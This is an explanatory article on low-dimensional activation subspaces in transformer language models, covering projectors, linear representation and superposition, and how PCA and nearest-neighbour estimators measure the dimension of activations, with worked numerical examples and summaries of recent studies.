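# Low-dimensional activation subspaces in transformer language models: what they mean mathematically and how they are found

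## What is an activation subspace?

An activation subspace is a set of directions in the space of vectors that a neural network computes while it processes an input. The term comes from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and it appears mostly in work on transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer represents each piece of a text by a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Researchers often report that one function of the model, such as keeping track of a digit in a sum, depends on only a few directions. If they are right, a person can plot the vector's coordinates along those directions, change them and see how the output changes, which isn't feasible with thousands of numbers at once.

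### The vectors inside a transformer

A language model splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix then assigns each token a starting vector. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta that researchers can download and inspect, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The vector at a position, as it changes from layer to layer, is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the stream instead of overwriting it. Writing h for the vector at one position:

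h′ = h + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers exchange information by "writing" vectors into the stream and "reading" them out through matrix multiplications.

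Attention heads move information between positions. Llama-3-8B has 32 of them in each layer. A head computes how much weight the current position should give to itself and to each earlier one, and it reduces the 4,096 numbers at each of those positions to 128. It then takes the weighted average of these short vectors and expands the result back to 4,096 numbers. Whatever the input, a head's output therefore lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers by way of a non-linear function and then compresses it back to 4,096. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the model's prediction of the next token. (The equations omit a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each part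 reads it.)

An activation is the vector at any one of these places on one input, such as the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token, or the output of a single head. Recording the residual stream after each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers on a 100-token prompt gives 3,200 activations, each a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

### Directions, subspaces and projectors

A direction is a vector of length one, and only where it points matters. Researchers sometimes use the same vector both as a direction and as a vector whose length matters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests. That study adds a vector to the activations, where its length changes the effect, and also removes their component along the line it spans, where its length is irrelevant.

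The span of several directions u₁, …, u_k is the set of all sums c₁u₁ + … + c_k u_k, where the c's are any numbers. Every span is a subspace, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in it. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 3) span only a plane, because the third is twice the first plus three times the second. The orthogonal complement of a subspace is the set of all vectors at right angles to everything in it. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a five-dimensional subspace of it has a complement of 4,091 dimensions.

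Any activation splits in exactly one way into a part inside the subspace and a part in the complement. To compute the split, place k directions of length one, all at right angles to one another, in the columns of a matrix U, and form the projector P = UUᵀ. The product Uᵀh gives the k coordinates of h within the subspace, and multiplying by U turns those coordinates back into a vector in the full space. The result is

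h = Ph + (I − P)h.

For example, the vector h = (3, 1, 2) has coordinates u₁·h = 3 and u₂·h = 3/√2, about 2.12, in the plane spanned by u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 1)/√2. Multiplying each coordinate by its direction and adding the results gives the projection Ph = (3, 1.5, 1.5). The remainder, h − Ph = (0, −0.5, 0.5), lies in the orthogonal complement. The squared lengths of these two parts, 13.5 and 0.5, add up to 14, the squared length of h.

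Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees within the plane gives the new directions (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₂ − u₁)/√2. The coordinates of h change from (3, 2.12) to (3.62, −0.62), but the projection is still (3, 1.5, 1.5). The same holds for every rotation Q of the axes, since replacing U by UQ gives the same projector, UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. A method that identifies a subspace therefore determines the projector P, but not a particular set of axes within the subspace. If it finds a plane that carries a two-digit number, labeling one axis "tens" and the other "units" requires separate evidence, even if the axes in the plot happen to line up with those digits.

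If you multiply every matrix that reads from the residual stream by a rotation, and every matrix that writes to it by the reverse rotation, the model computes the same function with different numbers in its vectors. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a 200-million-parameter model with a test loss of about 3.02. The rotation changed the loss by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. An individual coordinate of the residual stream should therefore mean nothing in particular, which is why researchers look for directions and subspaces instead of inspecting coordinates one by one.

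In practice, though, a typical layer in the same model had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with unusually large values. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute these outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the models learned equally well and had no such outliers in the stream. Inside the MLP, the hidden coordinates, called neurons, have a special status by design, because the non-linear function acts on each one individually.

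A subspace always contains the zero vector, but activations need not be centred on it. For example, the points (t, 0, 5), for all t, form a line that misses the origin, and the smallest subspace containing that line is a plane. An affine subspace is a subspace shifted by a constant vector c, usually the average activation. Projecting an activation h onto it gives c + P(h − c). Subtracting the average first can therefore change the dimension count by one. The average also matters in ablation, because removing Ph sets that part of the activation to zero, a value that may never occur in normal operation, while replacing Ph with its average keeps it within the usual range.

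### Features as directions

Why should a function of the model occupy a subspace at all? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form it says that an activation is a weighted sum,

h = h₀ + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where z_i is the strength of feature i on the current input, a_i is the vector that represents it, and h₀ is a constant offset. A feature can be any property of the input or of the computation, for example that the text is in French. The strengths may be complicated functions of the text. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out, only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

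The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equalled the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis by name in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify their methods without testing it.

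Despite those numbers, exactly what they assume is not fully settled. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two ideas, that each feature has a single dimension and that features combine by addition and grow by scaling. Olah considers the second the important one, and it allows features with several dimensions. For such a feature, we replace z_i a_i with A_i z_i, where z_i is now a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix A_i span a subspace. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two such numbers to represent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on the correct formulation.

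Lee and colleagues also object that the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear directions, can't be tested, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the "some". The strong version, that all features are linear directions, already has counterexamples. They propose stating the hypothesis only for a specific model, location in the model, feature and set of inputs. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why the feature must be specified. Linear classifiers reading its activations distinguished black from white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues used the same activations to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. A researcher who had tested only for color might have concluded that the board was not linearly represented.

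The weighted sum describes how features combine to form an activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats the ability to recover those features as a separate hypothesis, called linear accessibility. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a probe vector b_i whose inner product with the activation, b_i·h, equals z_i up to a small error. The probe vector need not equal a_i. Suppose that a model represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (1, 1), and that a text has cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3. Ignoring the offset, its activation is 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). Projecting this orthogonally onto the cat direction gives 5 instead of 2, because "happy" partly points the same way. The probe vector (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, because it is orthogonal to the happy direction.

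This is an oblique projection. It removes the unwanted part along the other feature's direction rather than at right angles to the subspace it keeps. Here (5, 3) becomes (2, 0), and the removed part, (3, 3), is the contribution of "happy". In general, if the columns of A are the representing vectors and the columns of B are the reading vectors, the projector is A(BᵀA)⁻¹Bᵀ. Setting A = B = U gives the orthogonal projector UUᵀ.

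Probe weights and steering vectors (vectors that researchers add to activations to change behaviour) are both lists of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B, but Yao and colleagues show that they are not interchangeable. If one changes the coordinates of the space by an invertible matrix M, a steering vector v has to become Mv to keep its effect, while a probe w has to become M⁻ᵀw to give the same output. Converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Any ranking of directions by how much the activations vary along them also depends on that choice, but the span of a set of vectors and its dimension do not.

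The ordinary inner product is a reasonable choice for the residual stream, since normalisation already uses it to compute lengths. It is harder to justify for the queries and keys inside an attention head, the vectors whose inner products set the attention weights. In the standard design, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention weight unchanged, so the angle between two keys can differ between two models that compute the same function.

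### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions contains at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. A language model presumably needs many more features than that. It also has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. The MLPs of Llama-3-8B contain 458,752 neurons, or 112 per dimension. Elhage and colleagues proposed that models use superposition, storing features along directions that are only nearly orthogonal.

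"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that very small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. Each network linearly compresses a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct the list. The reconstruction step adds a constant to each output and sets negative results to zero. With five features and two dimensions, what the network learns depends on how often the features occur. If all five are usually present, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each is usually absent, it stores all five in the plane, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

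Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, each of its two neighbours therefore has a false reading of 0.31, and the other two features have negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes these errors but reduces feature 1 to 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 from each and reads 0.62. Features 1 and 3 point in largely opposite directions, so they reduce each other's readings to 0.19. After the same subtraction, features 1 and 3 read zero, and only feature 2, which is absent from the input, has a positive reading. Superposition causes little error as long as such collisions are rare.

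Garg and colleagues prove that m features can be stored and read out linearly in a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m, if at most k features are active at once. They choose the feature directions at random, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. With enough dimensions, every pair has an inner product below ε/k in magnitude, so k active features, each with strength at most 1, change any reading by less than ε in total. Squaring the number of features only doubles the dimensions required, whereas doubling the number of simultaneously active features quadruples them. By the bounds in the proof, 4,096 dimensions are enough for a million features if at most four are active at once and errors of up to 0.5 are acceptable. Typical errors would be much smaller, because this bound assumes the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign.

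Garg and colleagues also show that a linear decoder needs nearly k² log m dimensions, while classical results on compressed sensing show that about k log(m/k) are enough if the decoder can be non-linear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear decoder can recover the feature, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear decoder can. A linear probe can therefore miss information that is present in the activations.

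*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sums up the picture in a chain of inequalities:

active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features.

A single activation involves few features, but across many different texts the activations may spread over the whole space. So finding that one function occupies five dimensions implies very little about how many dimensions the activations occupy overall. Llama-3-8B could hold 819 five-dimensional subspaces at right angles to one another, and many more if they may overlap slightly. The choice of prompts can also hide how widely activations spread. If a researcher collects activations on a thousand sums that differ only in their digits, the sample looks low-dimensional largely because most features stay constant across those prompts.

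When features are in superposition, the projection Ph onto a "digit subspace" also contains a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to that subspace. Deleting or replacing Ph therefore slightly disturbs those features too.

### Variation, readability and use

Saying that a variable "lives in" a subspace can mean three things: that the activations vary mostly within the subspace, that one can read the variable from it, or that the model uses it to produce its output. These can be true of different subspaces, as in the following artificial example. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, h = (10p, s, s), where p is the position in the text and s is the sentiment, two unrelated quantities with a variance of 1 each. Suppose also that the model's output depends only on the third coordinate. The first axis then contains 98% of the variance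 but has nothing to do with sentiment. One can read sentiment perfectly from the second axis, yet changing that coordinate has no effect on the output.

The claim about variation is that the part of h − μ outside the subspace, (I − P)(h − μ), has a small average squared length compared with h − μ itself, where μ is the average activation. Testing it requires no labels and no hypothesis about what the dimensions represent. Elhage and colleagues made an observation of this kind in 2021, when they found that the token embeddings of large models concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions.

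Readability needs a label for the variable being predicted. Applied to a subspace, Lee and colleagues' definition of "representation formation" requires a matrix W and a constant c such that WPh + c predicts the variable within a stated tolerance, on average over a stated set of inputs. The 99% accuracy on the Othello board is evidence of readability, but it does not show that the network uses the information to select a move. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but it would be odd to conclude that the pond represents the word. The two authors also warn that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the variable.

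For use, which Lee and colleagues keep apart from formation, one has to change the activation and look at the output. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input and replaces one part of the base activation:

h_new = (I − P)h_base + Ph_source.

In the earlier example, projecting h_source = (−1, 4, 0) onto the plane gives (−1, 2, 2), and the part of h_base = (3, 1, 2) outside the plane is (0, −0.5, 0.5). The model continues from their sum, (−1, 1.5, 2.5). If the subspace encodes the digit that the model is about to use, and the two inputs differ in that digit, the output should change to what the source digit implies while everything else about the answer stays the same.

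A coordinate must vary to carry a variable, but it need not account for much of the variance. In the artificial example, the axis that controls the output holds just under 1% of the variance, so a method that kept only the directions of greatest variation would have discarded it.

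## How many dimensions do a transformer's activations occupy?

Testing whether activations vary mostly within a few dimensions requires a large sample of activations and a method for counting dimensions. The choice of method matters a great deal, and published estimates for residual streams with 4,096 dimensions range from a few dozen or fewer to about 3,600. As *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) explains, linear methods assume that a single flat subspace, possibly shifted away from zero, approximates the data. Nonlinear methods allow the data to lie near a manifold, a possibly curved set that looks flat at close range, and infer its dimension from the distances between neighbouring points.

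### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a sample varies most. Take n activations with d entries each, subtract their average from every one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X. The covariance matrix is

C = XᵀX / n.

For a vector u of length one, the entries of Xu are the coordinates of the centred activations along u, so the variance along u is

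‖Xu‖² / n = uᵀCu.

The first principal component is the u that makes this as large as possible. Adding a multiplier λ for the constraint uᵀu = 1 and setting the derivative of uᵀCu − λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero gives

Cu = λu.

So u must be an eigenvector of C, a direction that C scales without turning. Multiplying both sides of Cu = λu by uᵀ shows that the variance along u equals the eigenvalue λ, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second component maximises the variance among directions at right angles to the first, and it is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue. The rest follow in the same way.

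Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 3. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 8, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2. The first component accounts for 80% of the total variance, while each original coordinate accounts for half.

If the columns of U are the first k components, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto the subspace they span. The variance this projection leaves out is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, and no other k-dimensional subspace leaves out less. Software usually computes the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of X instead of the eigenvalues, which is equivalent because σᵢ² = nλᵢ.

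### From a spectrum to a single number

Reducing the list of eigenvalues to one number requires a convention. The explained-variance cut-off is the smallest k for which the first k eigenvalues make up a chosen share of the total. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which equals m when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The effective rank has the same property, but it starts from the singular values. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, and

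effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, their squares, which are proportional to the variances, are 16, 4, 1 and 1 and add up to 22. The first two components account for 20/22, or 91%, of the variance, so a 90% cut-off gives two dimensions, a 95% cut-off three and a 99% cut-off four. The participation ratio is 22²/(256 + 16 + 1 + 1), or about 1.8. The effective rank, which uses each singular value's share of their sum (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8), is about 3.4.

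The last two numbers differ because squaring the variances makes the largest one dominate, while using singular values gives more weight to directions with little variance. Some studies compute the entropy from shares of variance instead of singular values, which gives 2.3 dimensions in the example.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) lists how many components are needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance at the first, middle and final layers of several models. BERT, Gemma and Llama follow similar patterns, while GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia show the opposite trend in their middle layers. The choice among the three thresholds is arbitrary. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) counts eigenvalues above a relative threshold, which it varies from 0.002 to 0.25. The count changes with the threshold, but its relation to the model's loss stays roughly linear across that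 range, so a comparison can be sound even when the absolute number is arbitrary.

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that manifold dimension, covariance rank and effective rank measure different properties and need not agree. It treats dependence on the coordinate system as a separate question. Rotating the coordinates changes none of the linear counts above, but stretching them can. Stretching the two smallest directions in the example by a factor of four raises the participation ratio from 1.8 to 3.4, even though the data still contain the same information.

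### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared the summed output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its MLP and the residual stream after the layer. For each type of activation, they collected 10 million vectors, subtracted the mean and dropped vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,520, roughly 60% of the 4,096 dimensions. MLP outputs and the residual stream reached around 90%. The effective rank of the attention outputs had a standard deviation of 0.4 over five samples of 10 million tokens, so sampling error is negligible.

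To see how much of this variation matters for prediction, Wang and colleagues replaced each activation by its projection onto the first k principal directions and measured the model's loss. They report the fraction recovered,

(L_zero − L_k) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Recovering 99% took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. These percentages do not share a common yardstick, however. Setting one layer's attention output to zero leaves the rest of the stream intact, whereas setting the stream itself to zero erases everything the model has computed about the text. The missing 1% is therefore a larger amount of loss for the residual stream.

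Attention outputs have lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every model and dataset that Wang and colleagues list, but the residual stream's relative rank is less consistent. The table gives effective ranks in the middle layer.

| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 768 | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
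| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 4,096 | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |

In Qwen3-8B, switching the input from Chinese text to code reduces the residual stream's effective rank by more than a third but hardly changes that of the attention outputs. Effective rank therefore depends on the input text as well as the model.

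The weights explain part of the low rank of attention outputs. A layer places the outputs of its heads side by side in a vector z and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O. For a direction e in the residual stream, let v = W_O e. The variance of the attention output along e is then

‖v‖² × (variance of z along v/‖v‖).

The variance of the attention output along a direction can be small because the heads' outputs vary little in the relevant direction or because the output projection matrix shrinks that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions with the most variance mostly reflect variation in the heads, while the drop in variance among the smallest directions comes mainly from the matrix. Wang and colleagues suggest an intuitive explanation based on overlap between heads, since 32 heads with 128 dimensions each could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if their output subspaces did not overlap.

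The low rank may also affect sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features are "dead", which here means that they never activate over 10 million tokens. In SAEs with 32,768 features and 64 active at a time, 55% were dead when the SAE was trained on the middle layer's attention outputs, compared with 8% for the residual stream after the same layer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the randomly chosen starting directions were a poor fit for the space in which attention outputs vary. When they projected the starting directions onto the top 768 principal directions, the number of dead features fell from about 16,100 to 4 in an SAE with 50 active at a time. With a million features, the same step combined with a different optimiser reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1%.

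This experiment shows that the starting directions matter, but effective rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual streams after layers 7 and 15 have almost the same effective rank (3,664 and 3,611), but with 32 features active at a time, 7% of features were dead at layer 7 and 46% at layer 15. Wang and colleagues describe the link as a strong correlation whose mechanism is unresolved.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

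Nonlinear estimators calculate dimension from how quickly the number of nearby points grows with distance. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. This holds even if the surface curves through a 4,096-dimensional space, as long as it is nearly flat and evenly filled over the distances measured.

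Let T_j be the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Among the neighbours closer than the k-th, the share that lies within a fraction u of the distance T_k should be about u^d. From this it follows that the logarithm of T_k/T_j has an average of 1/d. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, computes that average and inverts it:

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

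If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1.5, 1.8 and 2, the logarithms of the largest distance divided by each of the other three are 0.69, 0.29 and 0.11. Their average is 0.36, and its reciprocal, 2.8, is the estimated dimension at this point. Combining the estimates from many points gives an estimate for the whole sample.

TwoNN, short for two nearest neighbours, needs only the ratio T₂/T₁ at each point. This ratio exceeds a number t with probability t^(−d), and its logarithm again averages 1/d, so

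d̂ = [ (1/n) Σ log(T₂(xᵢ) / T₁(xᵢ)) ]⁻¹.

Half of the points should have a ratio above 2^(1/d). This threshold is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0007 in 1,000. Small irregularities in the distances can therefore change the estimated dimension considerably when d is high.

Gride, the generalised ratios estimator, compares more distant neighbours, usually the n₁-th and the n₂-th with n₂ = 2n₁. If μ is the ratio of their distances, its probability density is

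f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / [ μ^((n₂−1)d+1) B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) ],

where B is the beta function, and Gride chooses the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. For n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 the formula reduces to TwoNN's. Larger values make the estimate less sensitive to noise in the shortest distances, and they also measure the data at a coarser scale.

For language models, these methods give low dimension estimates that usually peak in the middle layers. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) examined six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 vectors per layer. The TwoNN peaks were all between 19 and 22, although model width ranged from 768 to 2,048. The MLE peaks were between 23 and 30, and the MLE fell to between 11 and 17 by the last layer.

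*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated the dimension of activations in 28 models on multiple-choice questions and arithmetic, using only the last token of each prompt. The estimates mostly lay between 5 and 37. In the multiple-choice tasks, they rose and fell sharply across layers for MLP outputs and changed more gradually for the residual stream. The peak often came at or shortly before the first layer where the correct answer could be decoded with the unembedding matrix. The paper describes this relationship as correlational.

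The estimates also depend on grammar. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences that nest clauses using "that" with otherwise identical sentences that join them with "and". In all six models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the estimates in the later layers were higher for the nested sentences.

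### How 20 and 3,600 can both describe a residual stream

Consider the closed curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2048t, sin 2048t).

One number, t, specifies any point on the curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. But if t is spread evenly, all 4,096 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The effective rank and the participation ratio are then both 4,096, and two principal components would preserve only 0.05% of the variance. A 20-dimensional projector therefore may not preserve activations whose intrinsic dimension is 20.

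PCA and TwoNN also give different estimates for real activations. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compares Pythia models of different sizes and finds that the PCA estimate grows in proportion to the models' width, while the TwoNN estimate barely changes.

Curvature is only one possible reason for the gap, since the nonlinear estimates are also biased downwards. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, drew 5,000 points at a time from solid balls of known dimension. Both the MLE and TwoNN underestimated the dimension, and the error grew strongly as the true dimension increased. This happens because high-dimensional spaces are hard to fill. In 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many points. With a few thousand vectors,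 even the nearest neighbours are not very close, so the assumption that each neighbourhood is flat and evenly filled may fail.

### Can the dimension rise from one layer to the next?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise towards the middle layers cannot be a rise in the true dimension. They use the pointwise dimension, which describes how the probability of landing within a distance r of x shrinks as r goes to zero:

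d(x) = lim log Pr(distance to x ≤ r) / log r.

A function is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor L. Such a function sends every point within r of x to a point within Lr of f(x). The ball of radius Lr around f(x) therefore has at least as much probability as the original ball. Taking logarithms and letting r go to zero makes the constant L irrelevant, and the result is that the dimension at f(x) is at most the dimension at x. A Lipschitz function can fold a line or bend it into a helix, but it can't make the line fill a square. (Continuous space-filling curves do exist, but they stretch small distances by unlimited factors.)

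Linear maps, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs, but that is enough for the theorem. Yet Schulte and Rügamer found that Gride's estimates of the dimension of last-token states rose in the early layers when they ran 10,000 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They conclude that the estimates do not follow the true dimension, even allowing for a consistent bias.

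This argument is convincing for image networks in which each layer's full output determines the next. It does not carry over directly to the last token of a transformer, because attention brings in information from other positions. Suppose two tokens have independent values a and b, and the state at the second token is (b, 0). If an attention head copies a into the empty coordinate, the state becomes (b, a), and the set of possible states grows from one dimension to two, even though every step is Lipschitz. The theorem limits the dimension of the joint state of all positions, which was two from the start, so the last token's state can gain dimensions up to the number the whole prompt supplies.

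In one dataset from *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026), all 10,000 passages end in the same noun. The last token's embedding is therefore identical in every passage, a single point of dimension zero, and all variation in later layers has to come from the context. Osman et al. also found that the highest dimension estimate for a dataset mostly rose with the length of its inputs. One would expect this if the last token collects variation from earlier positions, although the datasets differed in other ways too.

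A second problem with applying the theorem to text, which Schulte and Rügamer themselves prove, is that the true dimension of a language model's activations is zero at every layer. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many finite prompts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. The theorem still holds, but its inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. One can at least imagine a sample of images as coming from a continuous range of inputs, but there is no continuous path from one token to another.

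A researcher with 10,000 prompts measures how neighbour counts grow over the distances that occur in the sample. At a fixed distance, the factor L does matter. If a few hundred points are scattered over a strip one metre long and one millimetre wide, each point's neighbours lie mostly along the strip's length, so the strip looks one-dimensional. If a linear layer then stretches the width by a factor of 1,000, the same points fill a square and look two-dimensional, although the surface was two-dimensional throughout. A rising estimate is therefore compatible with Lipschitz layers, but it reflects a change in proportions at a particular scale, not a new degree of freedom.

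### What the estimates may track instead

Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in the early layers, which brings their ratios closer to 1. If a point's nearest two neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, the TwoNN formula gives a dimension estimate of 5.5. Adding 1 to both distances raises the estimate to 10.5. Schulte and Rügamer connect the growth in distances to the increasing length of the residual-stream vectors. Length alone cannot explain the rising estimates, though, because multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged.

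The entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which they also measured, fits better. It rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, closely following the Gride estimates. If a layer adds independent variation in new directions, it increases all squared distances by about the same amount, which would raise both the entropy and the Gride estimates. Schulte and Rügamer favour this interpretation, under which the supposedly nonlinear estimates largely reflect how evenly the variance is distributed over linear directions.

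The estimated dimension also depends on the composition of the dataset. Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of N = 10,000 passages, each ending in a noun, and varied only the number n of different nouns, so that each noun occurs m = N/n times. In most layers of Qwen3-8B, occurrences of the same noun cluster together. If an estimator compares a point's (k/2)-th and k-th nearest neighbours, both are in the point's own cluster when k is smaller than m, and both must belong to other nouns when k/2 is at least m. As n increases, the change from the first case to the second begins at n = N/k, where m = k.

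With k = 128, for example, the predicted changeover is at 78 nouns. In a dataset of 50 nouns, each occurs 200 times, and the estimate describes how one noun's representation varies with context (the "local" regime). With 250 nouns, each occurs 40 times, and the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged relative to one another (the "global" regime). With 100 nouns, the estimate mixes the two, because the closer neighbour can still be the same noun but the farther one must be a different noun. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and the predicted changeover appeared at every scale from k = 16 to k = 512, in all the other models tested, and with the MLE.

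Adding nouns lowers the estimate in the local regime and raises it in the global one, which can reverse a comparison between word classes. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. The average preposition occurred often enough to fill a neighbourhood of k = 128 points by itself, while the average noun occurred about four times. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each class and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

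The peak in the middle layers appears in both regimes, so it withstands this criticism. The criticism does apply to a second, sharper peak near the end of the network, which occurs only in datasets near the changeover between regimes. Osman and colleagues attribute this second peak to same-noun clusters loosening in the later layers, which moves the estimate from one regime to the other.

### Sample size, centring and outliers

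A set of n vectors spans at most n dimensions, or n − 1 after subtracting their mean, so the 1,800 vectors per layer in Mabrok's study could not have had an effective rank of 3,600. This limit is easy to overlook. In an informal experiment, tailcalled (2024, *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*) pooled the activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on one short text and found that the model needed 1,886 directions to assign the text its original probability. The text has roughly 75 tokens, so the pooled sample contained only about 2,400 vectors, and 1,886 is not far below that limit.

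The bias sets in well before the hard limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio is highly biased in small samples. For independent, normally distributed data, the measured value follows approximately

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/PR_true + 1/n.

If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, a sample of 1,800 activations would give a participation ratio of about 1,250 instead of the true 4,096. Chun and colleagues derive an estimator that corrects for this error. Its estimates for a large language model's activations did not change with sample size.

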